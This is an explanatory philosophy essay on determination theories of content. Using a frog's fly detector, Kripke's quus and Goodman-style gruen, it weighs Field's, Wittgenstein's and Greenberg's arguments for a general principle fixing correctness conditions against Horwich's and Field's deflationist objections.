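# Determination theories of content: why correctness conditions need a general explanation, and whether that explanation may have exceptions

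## Representations, correctness conditions and what fixes them

In the philosophy of mind and language, a representation is a state or symbol that stands for something and that can be correct or incorrect, or that contributes to a larger whole that can be. Beliefs, perceptions, maps, instrument readings and sentences such as "The sun is bright" are all representations. The word "sun" is one too, because although it is neither true nor false by itself, it helps determine whether sentences containing it are true. A determination theory of content is an attempt to explain, in general terms, what makes representations correct under certain conditions and not others. Philosophers disagree about whether we need such a theory and how strict its generalisations would have to be.

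A representation's vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries its content, such as a printed word, a pattern of neural firing, or a list of activation values in an artificial neural network. Its content is what it stands for. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, describes spoken and written sentences as ordinary physical particulars, vibrations and ink marks, that have the unusual property of being true or false. One content can have many vehicles. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, gives the example of John, whose belief that the sun is bright has the same content as his hope that the sun is bright, the English sentence, and the sentence's French translation.

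A representation's correctness condition is how things must be for it to be correct. For a predicate, a word that speakers apply to things, the condition is what they must apply it to in order to apply it correctly. Boghossian (1989) observes in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that if "green" means green, it follows immediately that the word applies correctly to green things and nothing else. He counts truth conditions as only one kind of correctness condition, since some philosophers explain meaning through what would prove a sentence or justify someone in asserting it. There may be more to content than truth conditions, since a person can understand the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" without realising that both name Venus. But according to Ryder, most naturalistic theories take truth conditions to be at least part of content, which is enough to raise the problem of what fixes them.

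### A frog and its detector

Suppose a frog has a detector state, D. D occurs when something crosses a certain region of the frog's visual field, and it triggers a snap of the tongue. Over a summer, D occurs 100 times, 95 times with a fly in front of the frog and 5 times with a drifting pellet that is about as small and dark as a fly but useless as food. D is the vehicle, but what is its content?

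If D's content is "fly", D is correct 95 times and incorrect in the 5 pellet cases. Those 5 are misrepresentations, which are cases where a representation keeps its content but its correctness condition does not hold. If D's content is "fly or pellet", D is correct all 100 times. The same is true if its content is "small dark moving thing", since the flies and pellets were all small, dark and moving. So the frog made 5 mistakes or none, depending on what D stands for. Two observers could disagree about the number of mistakes while agreeing about every fly, every pellet and every snap of the tongue.

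The two candidates that yield no errors also differ from each other. If a scrap of dark leaf blows past tomorrow and D occurs, D will be incorrect if its content is "fly or pellet" but correct if its content is "small dark moving thing". The summer's record contains no leaf, so counting errors in it cannot distinguish the two candidates. Correctness conditions also cover cases that have not come up. Boghossian makes the same point about "horse", which applies correctly to horses on Alpha Centauri and in Imperial Armenia, whether or not the speaker ever mentions them.

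People's choices settle the correctness conditions of some representations. In an example of Ryder's, the alcohol in a thermometer stands at 3.5 centimetres when the air is at 10°C. If some alcohol leaks out through a small hole in the glass, the column may stand at the same height when the air is at 12°C. The thermometer is then wrong because its users read that height as 10°C. Nobody reads the frog's state D in this way. One could postulate a further state in the frog that interprets D, but that state would need a content of its own, which would also have to be explained. Ryder concludes that, to avoid a regress, some representations must have their contents without depending on an interpreter, though he notes that philosophers who tie content to interpretation reject this conclusion.

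When we ordinarily attribute content to a representation, we assume that it can be wrong. If someone sees a cow on a dark night and takes it for a horse, we say that she is mistaken, not that her perception represented horses-or-cows-in-the-dark. Philosophers call the difficulty of excluding such disjunctive contents the disjunction problem, and they use it to test theories of content. In Shea's version, the unwanted content is "a fly or a moving black dot".

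### Which contents, and why those

"D is correct just when a fly is present" is a semantic claim, because it assigns a content to a vehicle. Someone could correctly assign contents to every state of the frog without any idea why those assignments were right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* distinguishes a semantic theory, which assigns contents to the expressions of a language, from a metasemantic theory, which states the facts in virtue of which the expressions have those contents. The same distinction applies to thoughts and detector states. Ryder's opening question about John is metasemantic, since he takes it for granted that John's judgement has the content that the sun is bright and asks which facts make it so.

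The metasemantic question is easy to confuse with a question about evidence. More data may help a biologist who wonders whether D stands for flies, but the metasemantic question would remain even if she had all of it. Boghossian stresses this point about Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, in which a sceptic challenges a speaker to show that by "+" he meant addition and not some deviant function that agrees with addition on every sum he has done so far. The sceptic allows the speaker complete knowledge of his own behavioural, mental and physical history. If no claim about what he meant can be justified even then, the problem must be whether anything in that history amounts to his meaning one thing rather than another, since he is not short of information about it.

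An answer to the metasemantic question has three parts. The first is a set of base facts, from which the theory derives content. The second is a determination principle, a rule that takes base facts to contents. The third is the resulting assignment of correctness conditions, which can be compared with the ones we had reason to expect. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Metasemantics and Metaethics*, describe the work of the first two parts for a proper name. A theory of "Aristotle" must explain which facts about a speaker's use of the name bear on its reference, and how those facts suffice to single out one man, however much speakers' beliefs about him differ. The possible base facts they survey include a subject's dispositions, her linguistic community, natural selection and, if there are any, irreducible facts about morality or rationality. Shea's requirements are narrower. In his usage, a naturalistic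 account has to connect content with properties that are not semantic, mental or normative. So a determination theory need not be naturalistic, although many of the best-known ones are.

Two crude rules show how base facts and principles together determine content in the frog's case. Suppose the base facts include the summer's record and some history. The frog's ancestors had the same detector and survived by eating what it led them to snap at, and flies were what fed them. On the first rule, a state stands for whatever has been present most often when it occurred. Flies were present 95 times and small dark moving things 100 times, so this rule excludes "fly". But "small dark moving thing", "fly or pellet" and the less specific "moving thing" all tie at 100, and the rule does not choose between them. On the second rule, a state stands for whatever made it useful to the ancestors to respond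 as they did. This selects "fly", which gives 5 errors, though it might equally select "food", which also gives 5. Neither rule is a serious proposal as it stands, but they show that different principles can yield different contents from the same base facts.

A determination theory needs contents at least to supervene on base facts, which means that there can be no difference in content without a difference in the base facts. If two frogs are alike in every base fact, their detector states have the same content. But two frogs may differ in their base facts and still share a content, just as two people can mean the same by "horse" after learning the word from different animals. How much supervenience rules out depends on what the base includes. If it includes only what goes on inside the frog, then two internally identical frogs must represent the same thing, even if one lives among flies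 and the other among beetles. If it includes surroundings and history, their contents may differ. Shea holds a view of this second sort, on which content depends partly on how a system is embedded in its environment. Supervenience guarantees that some function leads from base facts to contents, but it doesn't specify the principle that determines which function that is. *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a metaphysical explanation of meaning is incomplete until someone specifies the principle, because given only the base, one could map its elements onto meanings in any way one liked.

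### Where the term comes from

The wording comes from two sources, and its meaning differs slightly between them. In his 1989 survey of the debate that followed Kripke's book, Boghossian discusses "theories of the determination of meaning" and sets a condition of adequacy on them. If a property is proposed as the one in virtue of which a word has its meaning, it ought to be possible to read off from that property what the correct use of the word is. Boghossian credits the condition to Kripke and explains it by the fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. He calls this fact the normativity of meaning, a disputed label because many philosophers accept that words have correctness conditions but deny that any "ought" follows. The condition can be applied to the frog without the label. Any property of D proposed as the source of its content should settle whether the 5 pellet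 cases were errors.

"Determination theory" is a technical term in Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992), where it has a narrower use. Peacocke holds that a concept is made the one it is by its possession condition, an account of what a thinker must be able or disposed to do in order to have it. A determination theory explains how the possession condition, together with the world, fixes the concept's semantic value, which is its contribution to the truth conditions of thoughts. *Blueprint for a Science of Mind* (Ludwig 1994), a critical notice of the book, sets out Peacocke's example of conjunction, the concept that English speakers express with "and". A thinker possesses this concept, C, if she finds three forms of inference compelling without deriving them from anything else: from p and q, taken separately, to p C q; from p C q to p; and from p C q to q. The determination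 theory assigns to C the truth function that makes all three forms truth-preserving for any p and q.

In this case, the facts about the thinker do single out one value. The truth or falsity of a compound can depend on the truth or falsity of its two parts in sixteen ways. The first inference requires the compound to be true when both parts are true, and the other two require it to be false whenever either part is false. Together they fix every line of the truth table, leaving only the usual function for "and". Few concepts are this straightforward, and Ludwig counts conjunction among the most favourable cases for the approach.

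Peacocke's general recipe assigns semantic values so that the belief-forming practices in the possession condition are correct, meaning that the beliefs are true and the inferences valid. Ludwig finds this a bit too strong. A visual experience can be a rational basis for a belief without guaranteeing its truth, so he suggests requiring only that the practices be rational. The frog example shows why this difference could matter beyond conjunction. A rule requiring every occurrence of D to be correct would immediately exclude "fly" as its content, so the 5 errors would no longer count as errors.

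Schroeter and Schroeter adopt Peacocke's two-part division and broaden the second part. They want one account of what it is to be competent with an expression and another, the determination theory, of how the relevant facts fix its content. They add that the theory for any single expression must fit within a general one for language and thought. The dispute is over whether we need a determination theory in this broader sense, which covers words, thoughts and the states of frogs.

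The dispute is about two questions. Must there be a general explanation of why representations have the correctness conditions they have, or could each representation simply have the one it has? And if there must be an explanation, do its generalisations have to be strict, holding in every case they cover, or may they have exceptions, or hold only approximately or other things being equal? Shea leaves room for non-strict generalisations when he remarks that robust but not exceptionless generalisations connect different levels of explanation elsewhere in science, and that some kinds of content may be like that too. Such exceptions would differ from the frog's 5 errors. If D stands for flies, a rule that assigns it the content "fly" has given the right result, and the errors are the frog's. An exception to the rule would be a detector that met the rule's condition for standing for flies but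 stood for something else.

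## Why a list of symbols and their contents is not an explanation

Suppose a biologist has worked out what each of the frog's states stands for and listed the results in a table, with "D: fly" on the first line. She has a semantic theory of the frog, of the kind that García-Carpintero, in *Foundational Semantics I*, calls descriptive. Three arguments conclude that the table leaves something out, even if every line is right and no metasemantic question seems to remain. They differ on what is missing, so an opponent who answers one has not necessarily answered the others.

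### Valence and reference

The first argument comes from a criticism of Alfred Tarski's theory of truth. In the 1930s Tarski, a logician, defined truth for certain formal languages without using any undefined semantic term, and many philosophers who had thought the word "true" unscientific felt free to use it again. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, argues that Tarski had explained truth only in part. Tarski showed how the truth of a sentence depends on what its words stand for. A sentence made up of a name and a predicate is true if the predicate applies to the thing the name denotes, a negation is true if the sentence inside it is not, and similar rules cover longer sentences. But according to Field, Tarski did not explain what makes a name denote one thing and not another. His definition of denotation amounts to a list: a German name denotes an object just when the name is "Frankreich"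 and the object is France, or the name is "Deutschland" and the object is Germany, and so on through the remaining names.

Field compares this with valence, a number that chemists assign to each element and use to predict, at least roughly, which elements will combine and in what proportions. A chemist of the late nineteenth century could have defined valence with a list. An element has valence n just when it is potassium and n is +1, or it is sulphur and n is −2, with one clause for every element. The list would have been correct, but it would not have explained valence. Scientists did that early in the twentieth century, when they traced valence to structural properties of atoms. Field's argument can be set out like this:

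1. A correct list of elements and their valences does not explain valence in physical terms.
2. A correct list of names and their bearers does no more for reference than the list of elements does for valence.
3. If reference is a notion worth keeping, and all facts are explicable in physical terms, then reference has an explanation in non-semantic terms.

Therefore, if reference is worth keeping and all facts can be explained in physical terms, reference has an explanation in non-semantic terms that is not a list, and we should look for it.

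To show why a list is not an explanation, Field imagines that witches cast only finitely many spells. Someone could then define "cast a spell" by listing every pair of witch and victim. The definition would contain no terms from the theory of witchcraft, but nobody would conclude that witches were compatible with physics. Lists also don't help with new cases. A chemist who synthesises a new element must add a line to the list of valences, and she cannot work out what to write from the existing lines. Field adds that a list of names and bearers may fail for hypothetical cases, such as one in which people used "Germany" to denote France.

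Pruss (2009) suggests why the list of valences fails. A complete list need not be circular, since its entries don't use the word "valence", but nobody could know which entries to include without already having the concept. The biologist's table has the same weakness. She could compile it only because she already had some idea of what it takes for a state to stand for something, and she didn't write that idea down.

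Tarski's work is still not trivial. Chemists can work out the valence of a group of atoms from the valences of its elements and the way those elements fit together. Tarski's rules similarly build up the truth of a sentence from the reference of its words. Field admires these rules and objects only to the list that specifies what each word refers to.

The argument depends heavily on its third premise. Field treats physicalism, the doctrine that all facts are explicable in physical terms, as a high-level empirical hypothesis justified by its success in guiding research. If a woman has one son with haemophilia and one without, geneticists infer that the two egg cells differed in a gene. Because they accept physicalism, they also look for a chemical difference between the cells, and such searches have been very productive. When the search for a physical explanation of a notion fails, a physicalist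 may have to discard the notion, as biologists have discarded "has the same soul as". Field thinks truth is too useful to discard lightly. For example, if a friend comes back from Alabama and reports a foot of snow there, we judge that he has probably said something true and infer that there was snow in Alabama.

One way to resist is to deny that truth and reference play a role that needs explaining, and Field himself later moved towards a view of this kind. The other is to give up physicalism and accept as a basic fact that "Schnee" refers to snow. Field calls this position semanticalism and compares it to vitalism, the belief in irreducibly biological facts.

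Field concedes that even valence reduces to physics only approximately, because an exact treatment would run into quantum-mechanical problems too complex to solve. Chemists still use the notion because it serves its purpose. Field allows that truth might likewise need only an approximate reduction, though he insists that a list is not even that. His argument therefore supports a general explanation without requiring that its generalisations be strict.

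### Base facts without a principle

Saying that content depends on use, causes or evolutionary history gives more than a list, because it identifies some base facts. The second argument, which comes from Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, is that identifying these facts still does not explain content.

Glüer and Wikforss (2009), in *Es braucht die Regel nicht*, trace how Wittgenstein arrived at the problem. In the early 1930s he held that a word gets its meaning from a rule that guides the speaker. But a guiding rule needs some expression, perhaps a sentence or a mental chart, and people can interpret any expression in more than one way. Any further interpretation meant to settle the matter needs interpreting too, and so on without end. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he concluded that "Interpretations by themselves do not determine meaning", and on Glüer and Wikforss's reading he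 turned to the practice of using the word instead. They point out that it is still hard to explain how a speaker's finite use of a word could settle whether it applies correctly to things she will never meet. They don't find it obvious what Wittgenstein's final answer was, though agreement in people's basic reactions has some part in it.

Their claim that the later Wittgenstein gave up on meaning-determining rules is a minority reading. *Following according to a rule is FUNDAMENTAL to our language-game*, an article of 2024, describes widespread agreement that he took grasping a word's meaning to be grasping rules for its use. The argument about base facts doesn't depend on who is right. In their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Glüer and Wikforss state it without any claim about guidance, and they credit the lesson in part to Peter Pagin's *Rule-following, compositionality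 and the normativity of meaning* (2002). It has two premises:

1. If base facts explain content, then content at least supervenes on them, so some function leads from base facts to contents.
2. Many different functions lead from the same base facts to contents, and naming the base facts does not select one of them.

Therefore an explanation of content is incomplete until it includes the determination principle.

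Suppose the frog has two more states besides D. State E occurs when a heron approaches, and it triggers a dive. State K occurs near water, and it triggers a hop towards the water. Suppose also that the only candidate contents are "fly", "heron" and "water". Each state could have any of the three contents, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments. In 3 of them all the states have the same content, in 18 exactly two contents are used, and in 6 each state has a different content.

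We would all assign flies to D, herons to E and water to K. This assignment follows from the simple principle that a state stands for whatever is usually present when it occurs. But on a perverse principle, a state stands for whatever is usually present when the next state in alphabetical order occurs, with D coming after K. D then stands for herons, E for water and K for flies. This principle uses the same base facts and has no exceptions. Supervenience holds too, since two frogs alike in every base fact would have states with the same contents. Adding more facts about the frog's nerves or ancestors doesn't help by itself, because a perverse principle can use those facts too.

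A principle may also restrict the assignments without choosing one. If different states must have different contents, the 27 possibilities fall to 6. This requirement is holistic because it applies to the states together rather than one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* also describe principles that rank assignments by how well they fit some standard, such as making the subject's beliefs mostly true or giving the best biological explanation. Rankings can produce ties. Suppose we rank the frog's assignments by how often the assigned thing was present when the state occurred, and a heron was standing in the pond every time E or K occurred. Then "heron" and "water" fit both states equally well, and four of the 27 assignments tie for first place. Either the contents of E and K are indeterminate or something else, perhaps the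 difference between diving and hopping, breaks the tie.

Kripke's best-known example has infinitely many candidates rather than three, which makes it harder to think that common sense will choose among them. Suppose "quus" is a function that gives the sum of two numbers if both are under 57 and gives 5 otherwise, and a speaker has only ever added numbers under 57. If we count zero and treat 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as separate problems, there are 57 × 57 = 3,249 such problems. Even if he had answered all of them correctly, his record would fit both addition and quus. The two functions differ at 68 + 57, where addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. If we replace the 5 in the definition with 6, or with any other number, we get another function that fits the record.

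One response is to enlarge the base. Child (2019), in *Meaning, Use, and Supervenience*, argues that it should include speakers' dispositions as well as what they have done. He adapts a case of Wittgenstein's in which someone sees the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and announces that she can go on. In Child's version, two people say this and then get stuck. One, whom he calls Able, was disposed when she spoke to continue with 41, 55, 71. The other, Unable, never was. Their dispositions distinguish them even though what they wrote afterwards doesn't. Similarly, a speaker who has never met 68 + 57 may be disposed to answer 125. That counts against quus only if the principle gives weight to dispositions, and it must then specify which ones, since people are also disposed to make mistakes. Kripke argued that appeals to idealised dispositions fail at this point.

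Child also describes a popular proposal that addition is objectively more natural than any function like quus and is therefore more eligible to be what "plus" means. This proposal has the right form because it adds a base fact (naturalness) and a principle linking that fact to meaning.

If a theory names only base facts, it leaves open which contents they determine, but it doesn't follow that the world leaves this open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scott Soames accuses Kripke's sceptic of confusing two kinds of determination. The base facts may necessitate that someone means addition even if nobody could deduce this from them by reasoning alone. Child holds that meaning supervenes on non-semantic facts but denies that anyone can explain it in terms of them or reduce it to them. On that view, some function leads from use to meaning, but nobody can state it informatively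 in non-semantic terms. Boghossian (2015) takes Kripke's argument to show that content resists naturalistic reduction, though not that there are no facts about meaning. So this section's argument establishes what a complete explanation would have to contain, but not whether we can have one.

Pagin's version raises a different worry. He takes Wittgenstein's considerations, if they are correct, to show that rules do not settle cases before speakers encounter and decide them, and the same might seem to hold for a determination principle. But the regress of interpretations began because the rules that speakers follow need someone to grasp them. A determination principle is a generalisation about representations. It fixes what D stands for without the frog grasping it, just as the laws that fix potassium's valence apply without being consulted. The regress therefore gives no reason to think that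 a determination principle cannot cover new cases.

In the mathematical sense, a function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs, so one could state a determination principle as an enormous table with total descriptions of creatures on the left and contents on the right. The table would select one function from all its rivals, which would satisfy the argument's literal requirement. But it would still be a list, and Field's objection to lists applies to it in full.

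### What grounds content and what content is

Greenberg (2014), in *Troubles for Content II*, argues that even a principle that is neither perverse nor a table may leave something important to explain. He has in mind theories that give a thinker two ways of having a concept. For example, a physicist has the concept of an electron because she is disposed to use it in the characteristic way, while a layman who would get much of the physics wrong may have the same concept because he defers to physicists. If both routes work, two very different kinds of fact can give a thought its content, and we may wonder what they have in common.

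Greenberg puts the point in terms of grounding. One fact grounds another when the second obtains in virtue of the first. The arrangement of certain subatomic particles, together with the laws of physics, grounds the fact that there is water in a glass. But being water is not the same as having that arrangement, since other water is arranged differently. A long disjunction of every suitable arrangement would apply to all and only samples of water, but Greenberg denies that it would explain what water is. To be water is to be H₂O. Wrongness is a similar case, though its nature is still in dispute. Torturing a cat for fun is wrong, and most of us could name many other wrong acts, but even a complete list would probably not reveal what wrongness is.

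His example of regicide shows what an account of something's nature adds. Imagine a theorist who constructs pairs of cases in which the killer's body and mind are exactly the same but the surrounding society differs. She finds that one killing is a regicide and the other is not, and she announces that regicide depends on social facts. This is true, but mysterious until someone adds that a regicide is the killing of a king, and that whether a man is a king depends on his relations to other people. Philosophers have used thought experiments of the same kind to show that the contents of thoughts depend on a thinker's surroundings. Greenberg wants the counterpart of "the killing of a king". His argument runs:

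1. Facts of very different kinds can ground a representation's having a certain content.
2. A specification of those facts is not an account of what it is to have content.
3. Where a phenomenon has a nature, its nature is part of the explanation of why certain facts ground it.

So a theory that specifies only what grounds content does not explain what it is to have content, and we should look for an account that does.

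The third premise is the contentious one, and Greenberg defends it by asking which facts depend on which. In the example of the glass of water, the particle arrangement makes the stuff water, and to be water is to be H₂O, so the stuff is H₂O. If the arrangement and the stuff's being H₂O were independent, the arrangement would make the stuff water without contributing to its being H₂O, which is impossible if being water consists in being H₂O. If the arrangement depended on the stuff's being H₂O, the order of explanation would be reversed, and the arrangement could not be what makes the stuff water. The only remaining option is that the stuff's being H₂O depends on the arrangement. The arrangement therefore makes the stuff water by making it H₂O, and a full explanation has to mention that to be water is to be H₂O.

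The reasoning applies to more than water. For example, social facts make a killing a regicide by making the victim a king. By the same reasoning, if there is something that having content consists in, dispositions and deference give a thought its content by bringing that about.

Greenberg calls his considerations suggestive rather than demonstrative, and he makes several simplifying assumptions, including that a complete account of the phenomenon's nature is available in more basic terms. He extends the reasoning to partial accounts. Nobody has a complete account of knowledge, but it is part of the nature of knowledge that what is known is true, and this helps explain why someone's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris depends on where the tower is. He finds the reasoning harder to adapt to accounts that do not use more basic terms, though he thinks they can also shed light on grounding.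 He claims only that something's nature is part of the explanation of its grounds, and he accepts that some phenomena may admit no such account.

Greenberg does not think the explanation lies in the dispositions, because a scientist could understand what it is to have a certain disposition without knowing that it gives a mental representation its content. He also finds it implausible that the explanation lies in each concept separately. A theory that ties the concept of a dog to one pattern of use and the concept of an electron to another makes countless claims of the same form, and it would be strange if each were true for an unrelated reason. (Paul Horwich, who denies that meaning has any general nature, has to accept something close to this.) Greenberg is sympathetic to David Lewis's proposal that naturalness helps determine content, which Lewis made partly to deal with cases like quus.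 But Greenberg asks what having content could be, if the naturalness of a property helps make it the case that a thought is about that property.

He sees three forms the answer could take. Having content might be two things under one name, as jade is two different minerals. That would be deflating, because the theory of content would then have no single subject. Or there might be a unified account, as there may be for colour. Surfaces with very different reflectance properties can be the same shade of blue, perhaps because being blue is a matter of the responses that surfaces produce in people. Or having content might be unified but too basic for a complete account, as obligation may be. One person is obligated because she swore an oath and another because he knowingly accepted the benefits of a practice, and we can see why each is bound without being able to define obligation.

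Greenberg illustrates the unified option with what he calls the responsibility view, on which having a concept is being answerable to the standards that go with it. A layman can become answerable to physicists' standards by deferring to them, whereas someone who defers to nobody makes his own competence the standard. Both routes to a concept would then involve being answerable to a standard.

### How much each argument asks for

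The frog example also shows that the three conclusions do not form a ranking from weak to strong, with a reduction that is not a list as the weakest, a stated principle next, and an account of the nature of content as the strongest. One possible rule is that a state stands for whatever made it useful to the frog's ancestors to respond as they did. If this rule were correct and precise enough, it would give Field what he wants, since it is general and uses no semantic terms. It would also be a determination principle. Greenberg could still ask what representing something is, such that usefulness to one's ancestors could bring it about.

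The responsibility view has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is an account of what having a concept is, which is the kind of account Greenberg is looking for. But it explains content in normative terms, and Greenberg leaves open whether those reduce to anything more basic, so it does not satisfy Field. It also doesn't yet supply a determination principle. Until someone specifies which standards apply to the frog, we can't use it to determine whether D stands for flies or for food.

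So Greenberg asks for more than Field in one respect and less in another, while the argument from Wittgenstein supports the weakest demand. That argument also has the weakest assumptions, which are supervenience and the existence of rival functions. But its conclusion is weak on its own, because a perverse rule or an infinite table would count as a stated principle. Field's case against lists strengthens it, and that case doesn't depend on his physicalism. A semanticalist could agree that a table of creatures and contents explains nothing while denying that the real explanation must be physical. The best-supported demand is therefore for a general principle that is more than a list. Field's and Greenberg's extra assumptions bear on the further questions of whether the principle must use only non-semantic terms and whether it must be backed by an account of the nature of content.

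A critic of determination theories has to deny something different to resist each argument. She can resist Field's argument by rejecting physicalism or by holding that reference plays no role that needs explaining. She can resist Greenberg's by denying that content has a nature. The argument from Wittgenstein is harder to reject, but it applies only to someone who claims that other facts explain content. A critic who doesn't claim this need not supply a principle, but she then has to defend the view that representations simply have the correctness conditions they have.

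## The case against demanding a general explanation

One can refuse the demand for a determination principle by treating content as basic, as Field's semanticalist does. Oswaldo Chateaubriand asks why a theory of language shouldn't take the aboutness of words and thoughts as a primitive. Horwich (2008), in *Explaining Intentionality*, replies that what a speaker means by a sentence helps explain why she utters it, and her utterance is a physical event. If physical events have sufficient physical causes, meaning can only make this difference if physical facts give rise to it. So someone who believes in basic semantic facts must deny either that meaning influences speech or that physical events have sufficient physical causes.

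This is a good reason to think that content depends on other facts, but it doesn't follow that the dependence obeys a general rule. Several critics of determination theories accept the dependence but reject the request for a rule, which they think comes from a mistake about truth or about what scientists are doing when they assign contents.

### Horwich's route from use to correctness conditions

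The statement that "green" means green seems to relate a word to something. In *Meaning* (1998), Horwich uses the term "constitution fallacy" for the inference that whatever makes the statement true must also relate the word to green things. Collins, in *Horwich's Sting*, describes the fallacy more generally as the requirement that facts which explain meaning have the same form as the facts they explain. Such a requirement fails in many ordinary cases. For example, the statement that a bag of flour weighs 2 kilograms relates the bag to the number 2, but the bag's mass makes the statement true, not a physical link between flour and a number.

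Horwich thinks that this inference makes content seem more mysterious than it is. The word "planet" is true of Mars and Jupiter but not of Aristotle. If our use of the word has to bring this about through a non-semantic relation between the word and the planets, we need to find that relation. An obvious candidate is that speakers are disposed to apply the word to the thing. But on a dark night someone may be disposed to apply "dog" to a large, distant cat. We could add that the disposition must operate in ideal circumstances, but Horwich sees no reason to believe that there are circumstances in which speakers would always be right. Having one relation for colour words and another for substance words would not help much, since we would still have to specify ideal circumstances for each group.

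His own account doesn't need such a relation. It relies on deflationism about truth, the view that truth has no underlying nature for a theory to uncover. According to Horwich, we understand "true" by accepting conditionals such as "if a sentence means that snow is white, it is true just when snow is white". We understand "true of" in the same way. If we write GREEN for the meaning that "green" shares with its synonyms in other languages, his explanation runs:

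1. Speakers tend to accept "That is green" when they have the sort of visual experience that clearly green surfaces normally cause.
2. A word that speakers use in this way means GREEN.
3. A word that means GREEN is true of all green things and nothing else.

Therefore "green" is true of all green things and nothing else.

The description of speakers' use is adapted from Horwich's account of "red". The claim that this use constitutes meaning GREEN is empirical, like the claim that water is H₂O. Scientists accept that water is H₂O because its molecular composition explains its symptoms, such as boiling at 100°C. The symptoms of a word's meaning are its various uses, so Horwich looks for a basic tendency that helps explain them all. For a deflationist, the last premise is trivial.

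This gives "green" a correctness condition that covers leaves nobody will ever see. It also allows for mistakes. Suppose a driver sees a blue car under a yellow street lamp, has the experience that green surfaces normally cause, and says "That is green". She uses the word in the way that gives it its meaning, but what she says is false, because "green" means GREEN and the car is blue. Horwich doesn't have to separate good uses from bad ones before assigning a meaning, and he accordingly titles a chapter of *Reflections on Meaning* (2005) "The Pseudo-Problem of Error".

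Horwich rejects Boghossian's condition of adequacy, that we should be able to read off a word's correct use from whatever gives it its meaning. His defense uses an invented word, "schmoo". By stipulation, all and only plastic things are schmoo of every dog, so a credit card is schmoo of Pooch and a nickel is not. If a chemist discovers that plastic is XYZ, nobody will ask her to explain directly why XYZ is schmoo of every dog. She can justify her theory by what it explains about plastic and then apply the definition of "schmoo". Similarly, Horwich uses an empirical theory to get from a word's use to its meaning, and a definition to get from its meaning to what it is true of.

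The analogy works only if we define "true of" in terms of meaning. An opponent could reverse this and hold that we understand "means GREEN" partly through a prior grasp of "true of green things". In that case a theory of meaning would have to explain what words are true of, just as a theory of water had to explain its boiling point. Horwich replies that this would require the relation that nobody has found. But he admits that the failure of the most attractive candidate doesn't prove that none exists. If a theory based on causes or biological functions supplied one, his argument would lose much of its force.

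### Why this use goes with green

Let us say, adapting an example of Nelson Goodman's, that a thing is gruen if it is green and somebody observes it at some time, or if it is blue and nobody ever does. Every surface that anyone observes is then gruen if and only if it is green. But an emerald that stays buried forever is green and not gruen, and a sapphire that stays buried forever is gruen and not green. It is trivial that a word meaning GREEN is true of exactly the green things, and equally trivial that a word meaning GRUEN is true of exactly the gruen things, so we cannot use these facts to determine which of the two our word means. The answer depends on the claim that a word used as we use "green" means GREEN, and Horwich has not yet explained why such a word doesn't mean GRUEN.

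Horwich denies that he has to give a general explanation. Katzav (2004) reports in *Horwich on Meaning and Use* that, according to Horwich, we cannot explain why a property constitutes one meaning rather than a slightly different one. Such an explanation would need a rule linking a word's meaning to some non-semantic relation between the word and what it stands for, and Horwich thinks there is no such rule. Speakers apply the word "red" to red things when their colour is clear, so the word does bear a relation of this kind to them. But nothing in his theory implies that other words bear a relation of the same form to the things they stand for.

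Horwich could still give a reason for rejecting GRUEN. People who had a word for gruen things would accept that unobserved gruen things are blue, and English speakers don't accept anything like this about green things. The two words would therefore differ in overall use. This seems right, but it relies on our already knowing which sentences someone who meant GRUEN would accept. We have compared two pairings of uses with meanings we already understood, without deriving either pairing from a principle.

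For words in an unfamiliar language, Horwich can offer something more general. He finds it plausible that a speaker's word means DOG just when it has the same basic use as the interpreter's own word "dog". This rule matches other people's words with the interpreter's, but it doesn't explain why the interpreter's words mean what they do. It also doesn't help with the frog's detector state D, since no English word has the same basic use as a state that makes a frog snap its tongue.

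The example of the bag of flour also suggests that Horwich's criticism is limited in scope. The bag's weight doesn't consist in a physical relation to the number 2, but a general rule still assigns numbers to bags. A bag that balances two standard kilograms gets the number 2, and one that balances three gets 3. So someone can avoid the constitution fallacy and still ask for a rule that assigns meanings to uses. To reject that request too, Horwich has to argue that the facts about individual words need not fall under any rule, which is the position Greenberg found strange.

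Some philosophers also doubt that Horwich's use properties explain even the use of individual words. Katzav considers a chemist who conjectures that a flask contains phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once thought to give off. She doesn't accept that the flask contains phlogiston, so a tendency to accept sentences about it doesn't seem to explain why she uses the word. Horwich has a more cautious formula, on which meaning phlogiston by the word consists in a commitment to use it as phlogiston theory specifies if one accepts the theory. Katzav replies that using the word in a conjecture differs from that use too. In *Deference and the Use Theory*, Devitt (2011) objects that ignorant or mistaken people seem able to mean the same by a word as everyone else while using it very differently. Horwich appeals to their deference to other speakers, but Devitt doubts that Horwich can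 develop this into a satisfactory account.

Even if these problems have solutions, Horwich's theory is deflationary only about truth and reference. As Macarthur points out in his review of *Reflections on Meaning*, the theory reduces meaning to use and is meant to give causal explanations of what speakers do. Newton's theory of gravity is also compatible with deflationism about truth, but that doesn't make it a deflationary theory of gravity. So Horwich objects to the assumption that all explanations of why a word has its meaning must follow one pattern, not to reduction or to such explanations themselves.

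### Field's later deflationism

Field's argument from valence assumed that reference has an explanatory role and so needs a physical basis. By 1994, in *Deflationist Views of Meaning and Content*, he was defending a view on which reference has no such role. In the basic sense of "true" that he describes, a speaker who calls a sentence true says roughly what she would say by uttering the sentence herself, as she understands it. For her, the claim that "Germany" refers to Germany is close to a truth of logic, so she doesn't need a physical theory of reference to support it, just as she doesn't need a physical theory of "and".

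On this view, truth is still worth keeping because it lets us generalise. If a woman trusts her friend's account of his trip to Alabama but has forgotten the details, she can say that everything he told her was true. Without the word "true", she would have to say that if he told her it snowed, it snowed, that if he told her the roads were closed, they were closed, and so on without end. When she infers from his report that there was snow, she relies on him to say it snowed only when it did. His reliability has a physical explanation involving snow, light, his eyes and his memory, and this explanation does not require a relation of reference between the word "snow" and snow.

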